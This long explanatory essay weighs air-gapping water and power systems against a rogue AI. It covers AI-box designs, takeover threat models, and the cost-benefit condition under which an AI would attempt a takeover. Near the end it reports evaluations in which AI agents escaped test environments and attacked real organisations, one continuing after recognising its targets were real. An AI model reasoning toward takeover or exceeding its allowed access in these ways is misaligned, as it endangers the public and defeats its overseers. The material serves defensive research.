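# Air gaps and non-networked control as a defence against a rogue AI

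## What is an air gap, and what would it protect from a rogue AI?

An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless link between a computer system and outside networks. Anyone who wants to move a file across the gap has to physically carry it. Armed forces use air gaps for classified networks, and they are also used in stock exchanges, nuclear plants and the control systems of oil and gas fields.

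Some writers on AI risk propose air gaps, or something close to them, for power, water and other essential services. They reason that an AI system outside human control could command only the machines it can reach, and that it would reach most of them through a network. Several governments have recently given operators similar advice to protect against foreign states and criminals.

### How a command reaches a pump

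Suppose a town takes its water from a tank on a hill, and a pumping station in the valley keeps the tank full. An operator at a screen in the station sees that the tank has fallen to 40 per cent and clicks "start pump 2". The click sends a message to a control server, a computer that gathers readings from the whole site, logs what operators do and passes on their orders. The server sends the order over the station's own network to a programmable logic controller (PLC) in a cabinet beside the pump. A PLC is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machinery according to a stored program. The program first checks the inlet pressure, the motor temperature and the position of the outlet valve. If all three are within limits, the PLC closes a heavy electrical switch that connects the motor to mains power. A flow meter measures the change, and the reading returns to the screen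 by the same path.

Most of the time, the PLC runs without human input. Many times a second, it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the outputs, starting the pump whenever the tank falls below a level the operator has entered. The screen and the server form a layer above this loop, which people use to watch the process, change the set level and override the PLC. Engineers call this supervisory control, a term usually seen as part of SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The lecture notes OT Security Notes (2026) assign SCADA to equipment spread over distance and PLCs to local automation.

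Everything from the screen down to the PLC is operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT broadly in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) to include building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks as well as industrial controls.

An intruder can break into this chain at several points. Whoever controls the server can start and stop the pumps as the operator does, and can also put a false tank level on her screen. Whoever can rewrite the PLC's stored program can also delete the check on inlet pressure, after which the pump may run dry and wreck itself. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and three other federal bodies, describes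 OT devices as easy targets once they are on the internet, because their methods of checking who is giving orders do not withstand modern attacks, search tools find them quickly, and many of the devices attackers had targeted still had default or easily guessed passwords.

### Air gap, physical separation, isolation

The invented station has several outside connections that could let an intruder in. A cable carries daily volumes to the town's billing office, and a mobile-phone modem sends the level of the tank on the hill. The pump's manufacturer can log in remotely to diagnose faults, and the engineer on call connects from home. If the station had an air gap, none of these links would exist.

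Data can still cross an air gap, but a person has to move or review it. USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020) sets two conditions for an air gap: the two systems have no physical connection, and any logical connection between them is not automated. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a message to a network security mailing list, quotes a fuller version in which data passes "only manually". It also quotes a colleague's proposal to add "or wirelessly" to the first condition, which would make clear that a wireless modem breaks the gap. The *logical perimeter* entry in NIST's online glossary uses "air gap" for the point where a person with the proper authority reviews what leaves a system.

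People commonly conflate two further ideas when they talk about air gaps, but *CI Fortify* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) distinguishes them. The directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, led the work on this guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. CISA and other partners joined it, according to WaterISAC's notice for water utilities, *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*. *CI Fortify* refers readers to companion programmes in the United States, Britain and Canada, and New Zealand's cyber agency also issued the guidance, as *Advice for isolating vital systems* (NCSC New Zealand, 2026). Together with Australia, these countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

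A system is physically separate when it shares no switches, routers, servers, storage or other active equipment with less trusted systems. Isolating a system means disconnecting it from all others while it keeps running on its own.

The town could physically separate the station without isolating it. If it buys the station its own switches and server but connects them to the billing office by one cable with a firewall, the station is physically separate but not isolated, because messages still flow. If somebody pulls the cable and the pumps keep the tank full for the next month, the station is isolated. But if the operator cannot log in an hour later because the computer that checks her password is in the town hall, the station has been disconnected without being isolated.

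Physical isolation cannot come before physical separation. If the control server runs as one program among several on the machine that also does the billing, unplugging a cable cannot disconnect one from the other. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore treats planned physical separation as a prerequisite. It asks for both separation and isolation only around vital systems, meaning the minimum set needed to deliver the service. At the station, that excludes the billing but includes the screen, the server, the PLCs and the backup power supply, which nobody should be able to switch off from the office.

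An air gap in this sense is always in place, whereas an operator might isolate a system only during a crisis and reconnect it afterwards.

### The adversary

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developers' and operators' intentions and outside their control. Loss of control results if nobody can readily stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, sets two conditions for loss of control: nobody controls what a general-purpose AI, or a group of them, is doing, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

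*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control more broadly. It includes any case where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. That would cover incidents from which recovery is fairly easy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording of Bengio and colleagues because it is narrower, and bases its emergency response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

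An air gap addresses active loss of control, in which an AI works against the people trying to control it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes a passive form, in which people cede control to AI systems without any struggle. An air gap does not remedy this. If the town hands its pumps to an AI scheduler and over the years forgets how to run them by hand, cutting the station off from the internet leaves the scheduler in charge.

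Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely a rogue AI is. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. If an AI did turn against its operators, they write, the damage it could do would depend partly on how critical the systems around it are, what channels it has for acting on the world, and what it has permission to do. An air gap restricts the channels but doesn't change the AI's aims or abilities.

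A waterworks would therefore have to withstand an AI that has internet access and strong hacking skill, and that aims to direct physical machinery. It can write and speak to people who may not know they are dealing with an AI. At the outset, it cannot physically handle anything at the station. It need not aim to run the pumps. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. An AI that could only break the pumps would still be a serious problem for the town.

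An air gap works by removing the network connection, so it does not depend on an AI fearing punishment. Deterrence works on an adversary that weighs threatened penalties and changes its behaviour to avoid them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that an uncontrolled and highly capable AI would respond this way, so sanctions, legal liability and perhaps even force might lose their effect.

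The governments that recommend isolation are concerned with human attackers. *CI Fortify* cites state-sponsored hackers and cybercriminals as its reasons, and the Australian Signals Directorate's announcement, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, lists AI among the technologies that make malicious actors more capable. An AI agent built as a weapon falls between a human attacker and a rogue AI, since it is not rogue while it does what its makers intend. The distinction makes little difference inside the pumping station, because a forged order to stop the pumps looks the same whoever or whatever sent it, and a barrier against one kind of network intruder is also a barrier against the others.

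### Confining the AI or isolating its targets

One response to a dangerous AI is to confine it. Philosophers and computer scientists have long discussed whether an "AI box" could limit what a powerful system learns and does. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hardware design for such a box, based on a hypervisor, the layer of a computer that runs other software in an isolated environment and supervises it. The AI model runs on its own processors, which have no wiring to the memory that the supervising software uses. To use a network, a disk or an industrial actuator, the model must send a request to the supervising processors, which examine it, log it and operate the device themselves.

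The design has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works normally under supervision. The second restricts its inputs and outputs. The third cuts all its channels to the outside but keeps it powered, so that people can inspect its memory. At the fourth, the processors lose power and electromechanical devices reversibly disconnect the network and power cables. The fifth damages the cables, which must be replaced by hand before the model can run again. The sixth destroys the installation by fire, flooding or electromagnetic pulse. Seven administrators hold the controls. Three of them can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five. Mickens and colleagues chose this rule partly in case the model persuades some of the administrators to help it. If the regular signal between the control console and the supervising processors stops, the system goes offline.

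Guillotine is a proposal, and its designers concede that any discussion of such defences is speculative, since the AI they have in mind did not exist when they wrote. It also protects only against models that run on it, so it would not contain a copy running on rented servers elsewhere. Mickens and colleagues leave it to legislation to compel the owners of dangerous models to use the system.

Once an AI is loose, defenders have to track it down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what that would take, starting with identifying the physical machines the AI is running on, and warns that tracking it down could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

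Isolating the pumping station leaves the AI where it is and takes away something it might seize. This works even if no one knows where the AI is running, who built it, or how many copies exist. But the protection is as local as Guillotine's, since an air gap at one waterworks does not protect the next. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which is about AI agents built as weapons, recommends dividing infrastructure networks so that an agent that has got into a water-treatment controller cannot move on to power distribution. It also recommends manual overrides at each site.

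The term "air gap" is used both for containing a rogue AI and for protecting other systems from one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests containment, using an air-gapped machine to study rogue AI under realistic conditions. An air gap at a waterworks is there for protection, and it would work as well as before even if an AI escaped from the laboratory machine.

### Five routes into the pumping station

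Cutting the network links blocks only some of the ways an order from outside can reach the pump.

| Route | What it might look like at the station | Does an air gap remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A forged order or a new PLC program arrives over the office cable, a remote login or the modem on the hill | Yes, provided every link is gone, wireless ones included |
| Carried media | An engineer brings an update on a USB drive that also holds malicious code | No, and staff will carry more media than before |
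| Supplier | A replacement PLC arrives with malicious code already in it | No; only the supplier's remote login goes |
| Person | A caller who sounds like the duty manager persuades the operator to stop the pumps | No, though the person who acts must now be on site |
| Physical signal | Planted software exchanges messages with a nearby device by heat, sound or radio noise | No |

The protection in the first row is substantial. Over a network, an attacker anywhere in the world can send orders straight to a station's controls, see the result and try again, and can do the same to many other stations at once. Malicious code from a supplier and false telephone calls can also start far away and reach many stations, but once the network links are gone, they only work if somebody installs the code or believes the caller. The air gap requires removing every link. If the town removes the office cable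 and the remote logins but keeps the mobile modem because the tank is three kilometres away, an attacker can still get in through the modem.

Removable media (USB drives, discs and laptops that people carry between systems) become more important once systems are disconnected from the network, because people still have to transfer updates and records. The Australian Signals Directorate lists infected media among the added risks of operating in isolation, and notes that the machines that scan the drives for malicious code may miss their own updates.

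A supplier can deliver a system that contains an implant, which is malicious code planted in advance that can act later. An implant can do damage without a network if it is triggered by a timer or a particular reading from the tank.

Security specialists define an insider as a person with legitimate access who harms the system, whether knowingly or because someone has tricked or pressured them. The operator who takes the false manager's call is an insider, even if she is honest. An AI that can hold a conversation needs only her telephone number to reach her, because the station's air gap does not cover her telephone.

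Physical signals can cross an air gap through side channels or covert channels. A side channel is an unintended emission, such as heat or radio noise, that gives someone nearby information about what a machine is doing. It leaks information out but does not control equipment such as pumps. A covert channel is a hidden path that planted software uses to signal deliberately across the gap. It could in principle carry commands inwards, but it needs a receiver on the inside, and the planted software must first have entered by one of the other routes.

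## Why might cutting off infrastructure stop a rogue AI?

People who want to take infrastructure off the network reason mostly from what a rogue AI could reach, and need few assumptions about what it would want. Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI affects the physical world only through channels: the networks, machines and people it can reach.
2. An isolated system takes no commands from a network.
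3. The channels that remain are slower, less certain and easier to notice.
4. The isolated systems are enough to keep people alive, or to deny the AI something it needs.

Conclusion: a takeover, in which an AI gains lasting power over people against their will, becomes harder, slower and riskier for the AI.

Taking the town's pumps off the network makes takeover less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it blocks one plan and the AI may have others. *Option control* describes complete success as leaving an AI no course of action with more than a trivial chance of ending in takeover. The AI's motives would then no longer affect that danger, though they would still matter for other purposes. According to the essay, debates about AI safety often assume that nobody could achieve this against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. One reason given is that only another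 superintelligent AI could stop the first. If so, disconnecting infrastructure would not be enough, however widely it was done.

### An AI acts only through channels

A program in a data centre can turn a valve only by sending a signal to a machine that moves it or by getting a person to do it. That premise is close to a truism, and the dispute is over how many channels exist that nobody has thought of.

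*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence gives an AI little power without knowledge and control. Even a new mathematical theorem gives no physical control until it becomes part of an engineered system. The paper is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence, so withholding information from it is an unreliable check. The paper acknowledges two exceptions: an AI can run experiments at the speed of computation in purely digital domains, and it can gain control by manipulating people.

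Both exceptions matter at the pumping station, where an AI could rehearse its attack on a simulated PLC as often as it liked before trying it on the real one, and could telephone the operator. But even a perfect rehearsal and a correct guess about the station's wiring would not let the AI send a command across an air gap.

In a RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Moon looked for fundamental limits that would hold however clever an AI became. Vermeer and Heitzenrater apply this idea to security in their 2025 RAND paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They draw on limits in three areas: how much computation a problem takes, what information a message can reveal, and what it takes to move physical things. They call such limits primitives, the basic components of a defence. Protocols specify how to combine the primitives,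 practices keep the result usable for the people who work with it, and a threat model states exactly what the attacker can do.

In their worked example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. If AIvan can find encryption keys stored on a computer, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. As they assume AIvan has more abilities, they add metal shielding against radio leaks, then encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and finally a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

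The one-time pad illustrates a limit on what intelligence can do. Suppose Alice sends one letter, moved along the alphabet by a random number from 0 to 25 that only she and Bob know. AIvan intercepts a Q. Each of the 26 possible letters would have produced that Q under exactly one of the 26 shifts, and all the shifts were equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing from the Q about which letter she sent. The same holds for a long message if every letter gets its own random shift. Greater intelligence wouldn't help AIvan decipher it, because the intercepted text contains no information about which letters Alice sent. AIvan would have to steal the key or talk someone into handing it over.

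Limits on computation give weaker support. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, has no practical bearing on what an AI can do. Its results mostly concern methods that solve every case of a problem, and how much computation those methods need as the cases grow without limit. An attacker has to solve only one particular case, and a shortcut may be enough. This is a fair objection to relying on ordinary encryption, which depends on certain calculations taking too long to finish. It doesn't apply to the one-time pad or a missing cable. At the station, the relevant limit is physical, because a signal needs something to travel through.

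Vermeer and Heitzenrater present all this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They hope for "not invulnerability, but deliberate cost imposition", with defences that use up the attacker's time and make it more likely that someone notices.

### An isolated system takes no network commands

This premise is true by definition if the isolation is real. The usual objection is that any complex device can be hacked. The software in a PLC contains mistakes, and an AI might find some that no human has found in twenty years.

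A rogue AI might find flaws that people have missed, but it can exploit a flaw only if it can feed the device the input that triggers it. A network attacker can't reach a PLC that has no link to the outside, even if the PLC has a hundred undiscovered flaws. Flaws still matter where inputs can get in, such as through an update on a USB drive or a replacement part. Keeping those devices simple helps. A controller that runs one fixed program from memory it cannot rewrite has fewer openings for an attack than an office computer that opens documents and fetches its own updates, although somebody has to visit the site to correct a fault.

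An attacker may not need much intelligence to do damage over a network. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar give the example of WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that spread around the world in 2017. Each was a few hundred kilobytes long and could not adapt, but together they caused more than $14 billion in damage. Dubber and Lazar attribute this partly to how easily software can read a network. Messages follow published formats and are labelled by type, so an attacking program can interpret them much more easily than a robot can interpret a camera image.

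In a short blog post, *The Galactica option*, Robin Sloan (2026) asks whether the rush to strengthen cyberdefence should include the choice to "just disconnect it". The title presumably refers to *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series in which an old warship survives an attack by machines because its computers are not networked. Sloan doubts that most things need to be online, including home refrigerators and electricity substations, and is especially firm about his car. He thinks many of them were connected during the fashion for "smart" devices simply because they could be.

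He estimates that an air gap improves a system's baseline security "by about 1000X". He cites no measurement, so the figure is best read as a guess. It is also unclear whether he means a thousandfold fall in the number of successful break-ins or a thousandfold rise in the effort each one takes. Either number would differ between a station whose staff plug in a USB drive every morning and one whose staff do so once a year.

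Sloan allows that disconnection isn't foolproof, since somebody once carried a USB stick into an isolated Iranian centrifuge plant. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary on the RAND paper, argues much more strongly that because attackers with human intelligence have already beaten air gaps, nobody should expect them to hold by default against a superintelligence. That is right about air gaps as a whole, but it doesn't refute this premise, because the code in Iran was carried in by hand. The question is then how well the ways in that don't use a network would work for a rogue AI.

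### Slower, less certain and easier to notice

An air gap slows an attacker down. Over a network, an attacker can retry a failed attack within seconds, but malicious code on a USB drive moves only when someone carries it, and if it fails the attacker may not learn why. Code that gets across can still do harm quickly. It could take a year to reach a pumping station and then wreck a pump in a minute, so the delay helps defenders only if they use it to search for intrusions.

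The claim about certainty depends mostly on whether an AI can persuade people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater assume that any attempt at persuasion could fail, and that each one risks exposing the AI. They suggest making persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorise an action, or by splitting a secret among them so that no one person can give it away.

Suppose, for illustration, that three waterworks employees must approve any new program before anyone loads it into the pumps, and that an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that it persuades all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But a convincing forged order from head office could fool all three at once. If whatever fools one employee always fools the others, the chance is still 20 per cent.

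The number of targets also matters. An AI that tries the same approach at 1,000 waterworks, with a 0.8 per cent chance at each, will succeed at about eight. That would harm eight or so towns but fall far short of controlling a country's water, and the AI will have been refused about 992 times. The RAND paper concludes that defenders can reliably make AIvan's chance vanishingly small by placing several people in series. The forum commentary calls the treatment of persuasion the paper's stronger part, but leaves open whether this conclusion is true.

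Those 992 refusals serve as a warning only if the operators report them and someone compares the reports. An operator who hangs up on a strange caller without reporting it protects only her own station. Somani and colleagues found that governments and others lack a common framework for analysing and responding to loss of control, and that there is no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to it.

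Attacks on a network are also hard to notice, so the comparison may still favour the air gap. Dubber and Lazar list four data thefts, including the Anthem breach and the 2024 AT&T leak, in which hundreds of gigabytes were taken without timely detection. They argue from these cases that a large AI model could copy itself around the world unseen. The cases also show that operators can count on little warning while their systems are connected to a network.

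### Would the isolated systems be enough?

The fourth premise contains two claims, and either is enough for the argument. The first is that the isolated systems might supply enough for people to live on while the rest of the network is unusable or hostile. The second is that these systems might include something the AI needs.

A waterworks isolated from the network still needs electricity for its pumps and chemicals to treat the water. If its chlorine supplier takes orders only online, the town has safe water only until the chlorine runs out. Ross Gruetzemacher, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, thinks that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains. He would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. He also names medicines,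 and natural gas in cold places in midwinter.

Dubber and Lazar recommend that operators keep manual signalling systems, recovery procedures that work without a network, and paper or other non-digital copies of critical records. They also recommend manual overrides for emergencies, but waterworks would normally still run digitally.

As for what an AI cannot do without, Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies":

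- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production, such as factories
- power generation and distribution

He argues that an advanced AI needs all five to function at global scale, though only some of them could be enough to sustain it in one place or region. The order runs roughly from least to most collateral damage, so shutting down data centres would hurt people less than shutting down the power.

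People and data centres draw power from the same grid, so a power station that is isolated from computer networks but keeps running still supplies the AI. But if nothing on a network can command the station's breakers, the AI can neither black out the town nor stop the staff from cutting off a data centre. Gruetzemacher proposes that all large-scale generation and distribution have a rapid shutdown that people operate physically and that no cyberattack alone can bypass. Restarting would require two people to prove in person that they were authorised to do it. He suggests something similar for robots, which would stop working unless equipment under human control kept authorising them.

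These measures can move scenarios from what Gruetzemacher calls "impossible" to "extremely costly". If an AI runs the grid, the factories and the robots and has locked people out of all three, regaining control may be impossible. If staff can still open the breakers by hand, people can take back control from an equally capable AI, though doing so would cause a terrible blackout. Gruetzemacher proposes listing every scenario in which recovery would be impossible and finding a safeguard that would make recovery possible in each, starting with the easiest. He expects the list to need a large panel of experts and constant revision, and he does not know which organisation could manage it.

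He also holds that planning only for human attackers is unacceptable, because a safeguard that stops them may leave openings for an AI. The Five Eyes agencies wrote their isolation guidance with human attackers in mind, so by his standard it would need checking for such openings.

The AI's survival dependencies give people less control over it than the list suggests. Dubber and Lazar note that a robot weapon that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself without either. Each copy still needs a computer with power, but there are billions of computers, and people may not know which ones the AI is using. Gruetzemacher accepts that the authorities might have to shut down infrastructure indiscriminately. In that case, the two claims in the premise depend on each other, because a country can cut off an AI's power only for as long as its own people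 can get by without electricity.

### Does resilience deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience could discourage an AI from trying to take over at all. A takeover would be harder to plan because fewer routes would be certain to succeed. A government would also be more willing to order a blackout if it knew its towns would still have water, which would make the threat of a shutdown credible.

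The first of these mechanisms works as long as the AI estimates its chances and holds back when they are poor. It doesn't depend on a threat of punishment, which a rogue AI might ignore.

How low the chance of success must be to deter an AI from attempting a takeover depends on what the AI gives up by trying. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and carrying on as it is at 20. An attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 20 per cent, so isolation that cuts the chance from 30 per cent to 5 would deter it. If the AI instead expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has other aims, carrying on is worth perhaps 1, and any chance above 1 per cent is worth taking. In general, where S is the value of carrying on, F that of failing and V that of succeeding, the AI gains by attempting a takeover when its chance of success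 exceeds (S − F) / (V − F). Isolation lowers the chance of success but does not stop this threshold from falling.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems which know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. An AI that overrates its own abilities would not be deterred either. He offers no experiments on whether hardened infrastructure deters AI systems, so deterrence is best treated as a possible bonus.

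### Pathogens, new science and patience

An AI might not target infrastructure. It could design a pathogen and find someone to make it, and an air gap at the waterworks would not stop this. The air gap could even make matters worse, because a station that nobody can run remotely needs healthy staff on site. The forum commentary describes an AI that kills one per cent of the world's population to show its power and frightens the rest into submission. People who give in to such a threat may operate the pumps on the AI's behalf.

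One reply is that a pathogen also has to reach the world through a channel, because somebody has to supply the materials, run the equipment and release the result. Gruetzemacher therefore wants regulators to monitor production equipment for bioengineering and for atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. He concedes that such regulation is politically harder than security engineering. Regulating this equipment is a separate defence from an air gap, and the fourth premise fails without it or something like it, because pumps and breakers that nobody can hack would not protect people from an engineered epidemic.

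The case for cutting off infrastructure is weaker if the AI uses new science, because defenders cannot close a channel that nobody has imagined. According to the commentary, a superintelligence might invent a weapon as far beyond present knowledge as the atomic bomb once was, or divert a large object in space towards the Earth. Either would still take machines, materials and time, which defenders should watch under the first premise.

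The commentary's author also believes that the RAND approach assumes AI will improve slowly, because re-evaluating its safeguards repeatedly and thoroughly may take years. He does not dismiss the approach. Aligning an AI's aims with human interests protects people only from the AIs whose makers have done it, and anyone with a copy of an open model can remove the alignment. The protection offered by infrastructure that resists attack does not depend on whether an AI is aligned.

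An AI whose chances are poor today could also wait, behaving well for ten years while people connect infrastructure to networks and hand over control of it. Gruetzemacher describes a more active version, in which an AI that expects defeat hides pieces of itself on thousands of household devices. A small program reads the news and reassembles the AI when reports suggest that people are lifting their emergency measures. The reassembled AI would run slowly, but it would know why the last attempt failed.

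Waiting is risky for the AI too, since its developers may replace it first. If they don't, whether waiting works depends on whether people put the town's pumps online, and so far they have mostly chosen to. Dubber and Lazar observe that advice to segment networks and keep analogue backups is old, and that operators often ignore it because of the cost or because they trust their existing digital defences.

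RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* warns that societies must develop the tools for a crisis long before it comes, and asks which investments would be worth making even if it never came. Isolation is a reasonable candidate because it also keeps out human hackers. It may also help with lesser AI failures. RAND expects misbehaving AI, from small mistakes to physical damage, to become an ordinary risk for businesses and governments. These everyday benefits could well justify removing the modem from the tank on the hill. They would less easily justify months of stored food or the staff to run every pump by hand, and the fourth premise depends most on those measures.

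## How far have AI systems got into real networks and control systems?

The case for isolation depends on whether AI systems can break into the networks that now connect pumps and breakers to the outside world. By the end of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one) could take over simulated company networks. In one laboratory, they had moved real industrial equipment. Some had also broken into real organisations during tests that went wrong.

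### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can attack networks by using simulated ones called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

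AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. By July an early version of Claude Opus 5 had finished in 8 of 10, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, as quoted in onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*.

These attempts were easier than a real break-in. The agents started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

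AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", and published the results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research sections, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in for an attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agent had to gain administrator control of the research section. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

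*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run lost to an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details.

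Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him as saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His advice included being able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

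Other testers found more limited abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra was one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, so the difference in targets probably explains the different results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open tests released before the Astra models, found that agents performed inconsistently from run to run and struggled with long chains of steps. When they met active defences, they also left warning signs that might allow an alert security team to catch them.

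Few small waterworks have such a team on duty at night. If the town's pumping station relies on a firewall between the billing office and the control server, a 15-hour attack could start on Friday evening and finish long before anyone comes in on Monday.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are also gaining the ability to attack networks. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished "The Last Ones" in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, placed Kimi K3 well below the best models. Haigh, however, put the lag at four to six months and expected open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. No developer can recall a downloaded model or switch it off, so a defence at the waterworks becomes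 more valuable as these models improve.

### Industrial controls in the laboratory

AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both failed it at first. According to The Decoder, both got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the control system, so their failures are little evidence of whether they could attack the controls themselves. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This network was undefended too, and the model again started with access. Judging by its list of posts, AISI had published no newer result on an industrial range by late October.

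Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, tested models on real hardware in a Virginia laboratory that imitated a factory. The laboratory had PLCs, operator screens, a motor drive and a robotic arm, on a network cut off from the outside. The firm told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no engineering documents. The models met all eight of the firm's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model took control of the arm and moved it.

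The two models Booz Allen used had to stop for human approval before exploiting a weakness or causing a physical effect, as the Greek site InfoCom explains in *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Booz Allen has not named the models and describes its findings as preliminary.

In one test, a supervisory computer had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone controlling that computer could have commanded the PLCs while showing the operators false readings. The control server at the pumping station is in the same position.

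Firewalls and divisions within the network slowed the models and blocked some of their actions. In one run, the models couldn't start a motor remotely because it was set to local control. But they often found another way, mostly by using the equipment's normal functions and default passwords.

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, asked 10 AI models to plan attacks on water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts, while the strongest open-weight model did so in 36.2 per cent. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and the plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access the models did not have. The study did not test whether a model could find a target by itself or carry out its plan.

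### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, and compromised accounts at other online services. *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей*, an article in the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, reports that the agents had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The environment was therefore isolated by software, because a software flaw cannot connect a machine that is physically disconnected from the network.

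Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests and found three in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Irregular provided the test environment. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had reached the public internet from an Irregular test in the same way.

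The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that they were real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 first concluded that it was on the live internet, then went back to treating the exercise as a simulation. Only the newest, an internal research model, stopped on its own, and Anthropic thought it had still gone too far. An operator who leaves a connection open cannot rely on the model not to use it.

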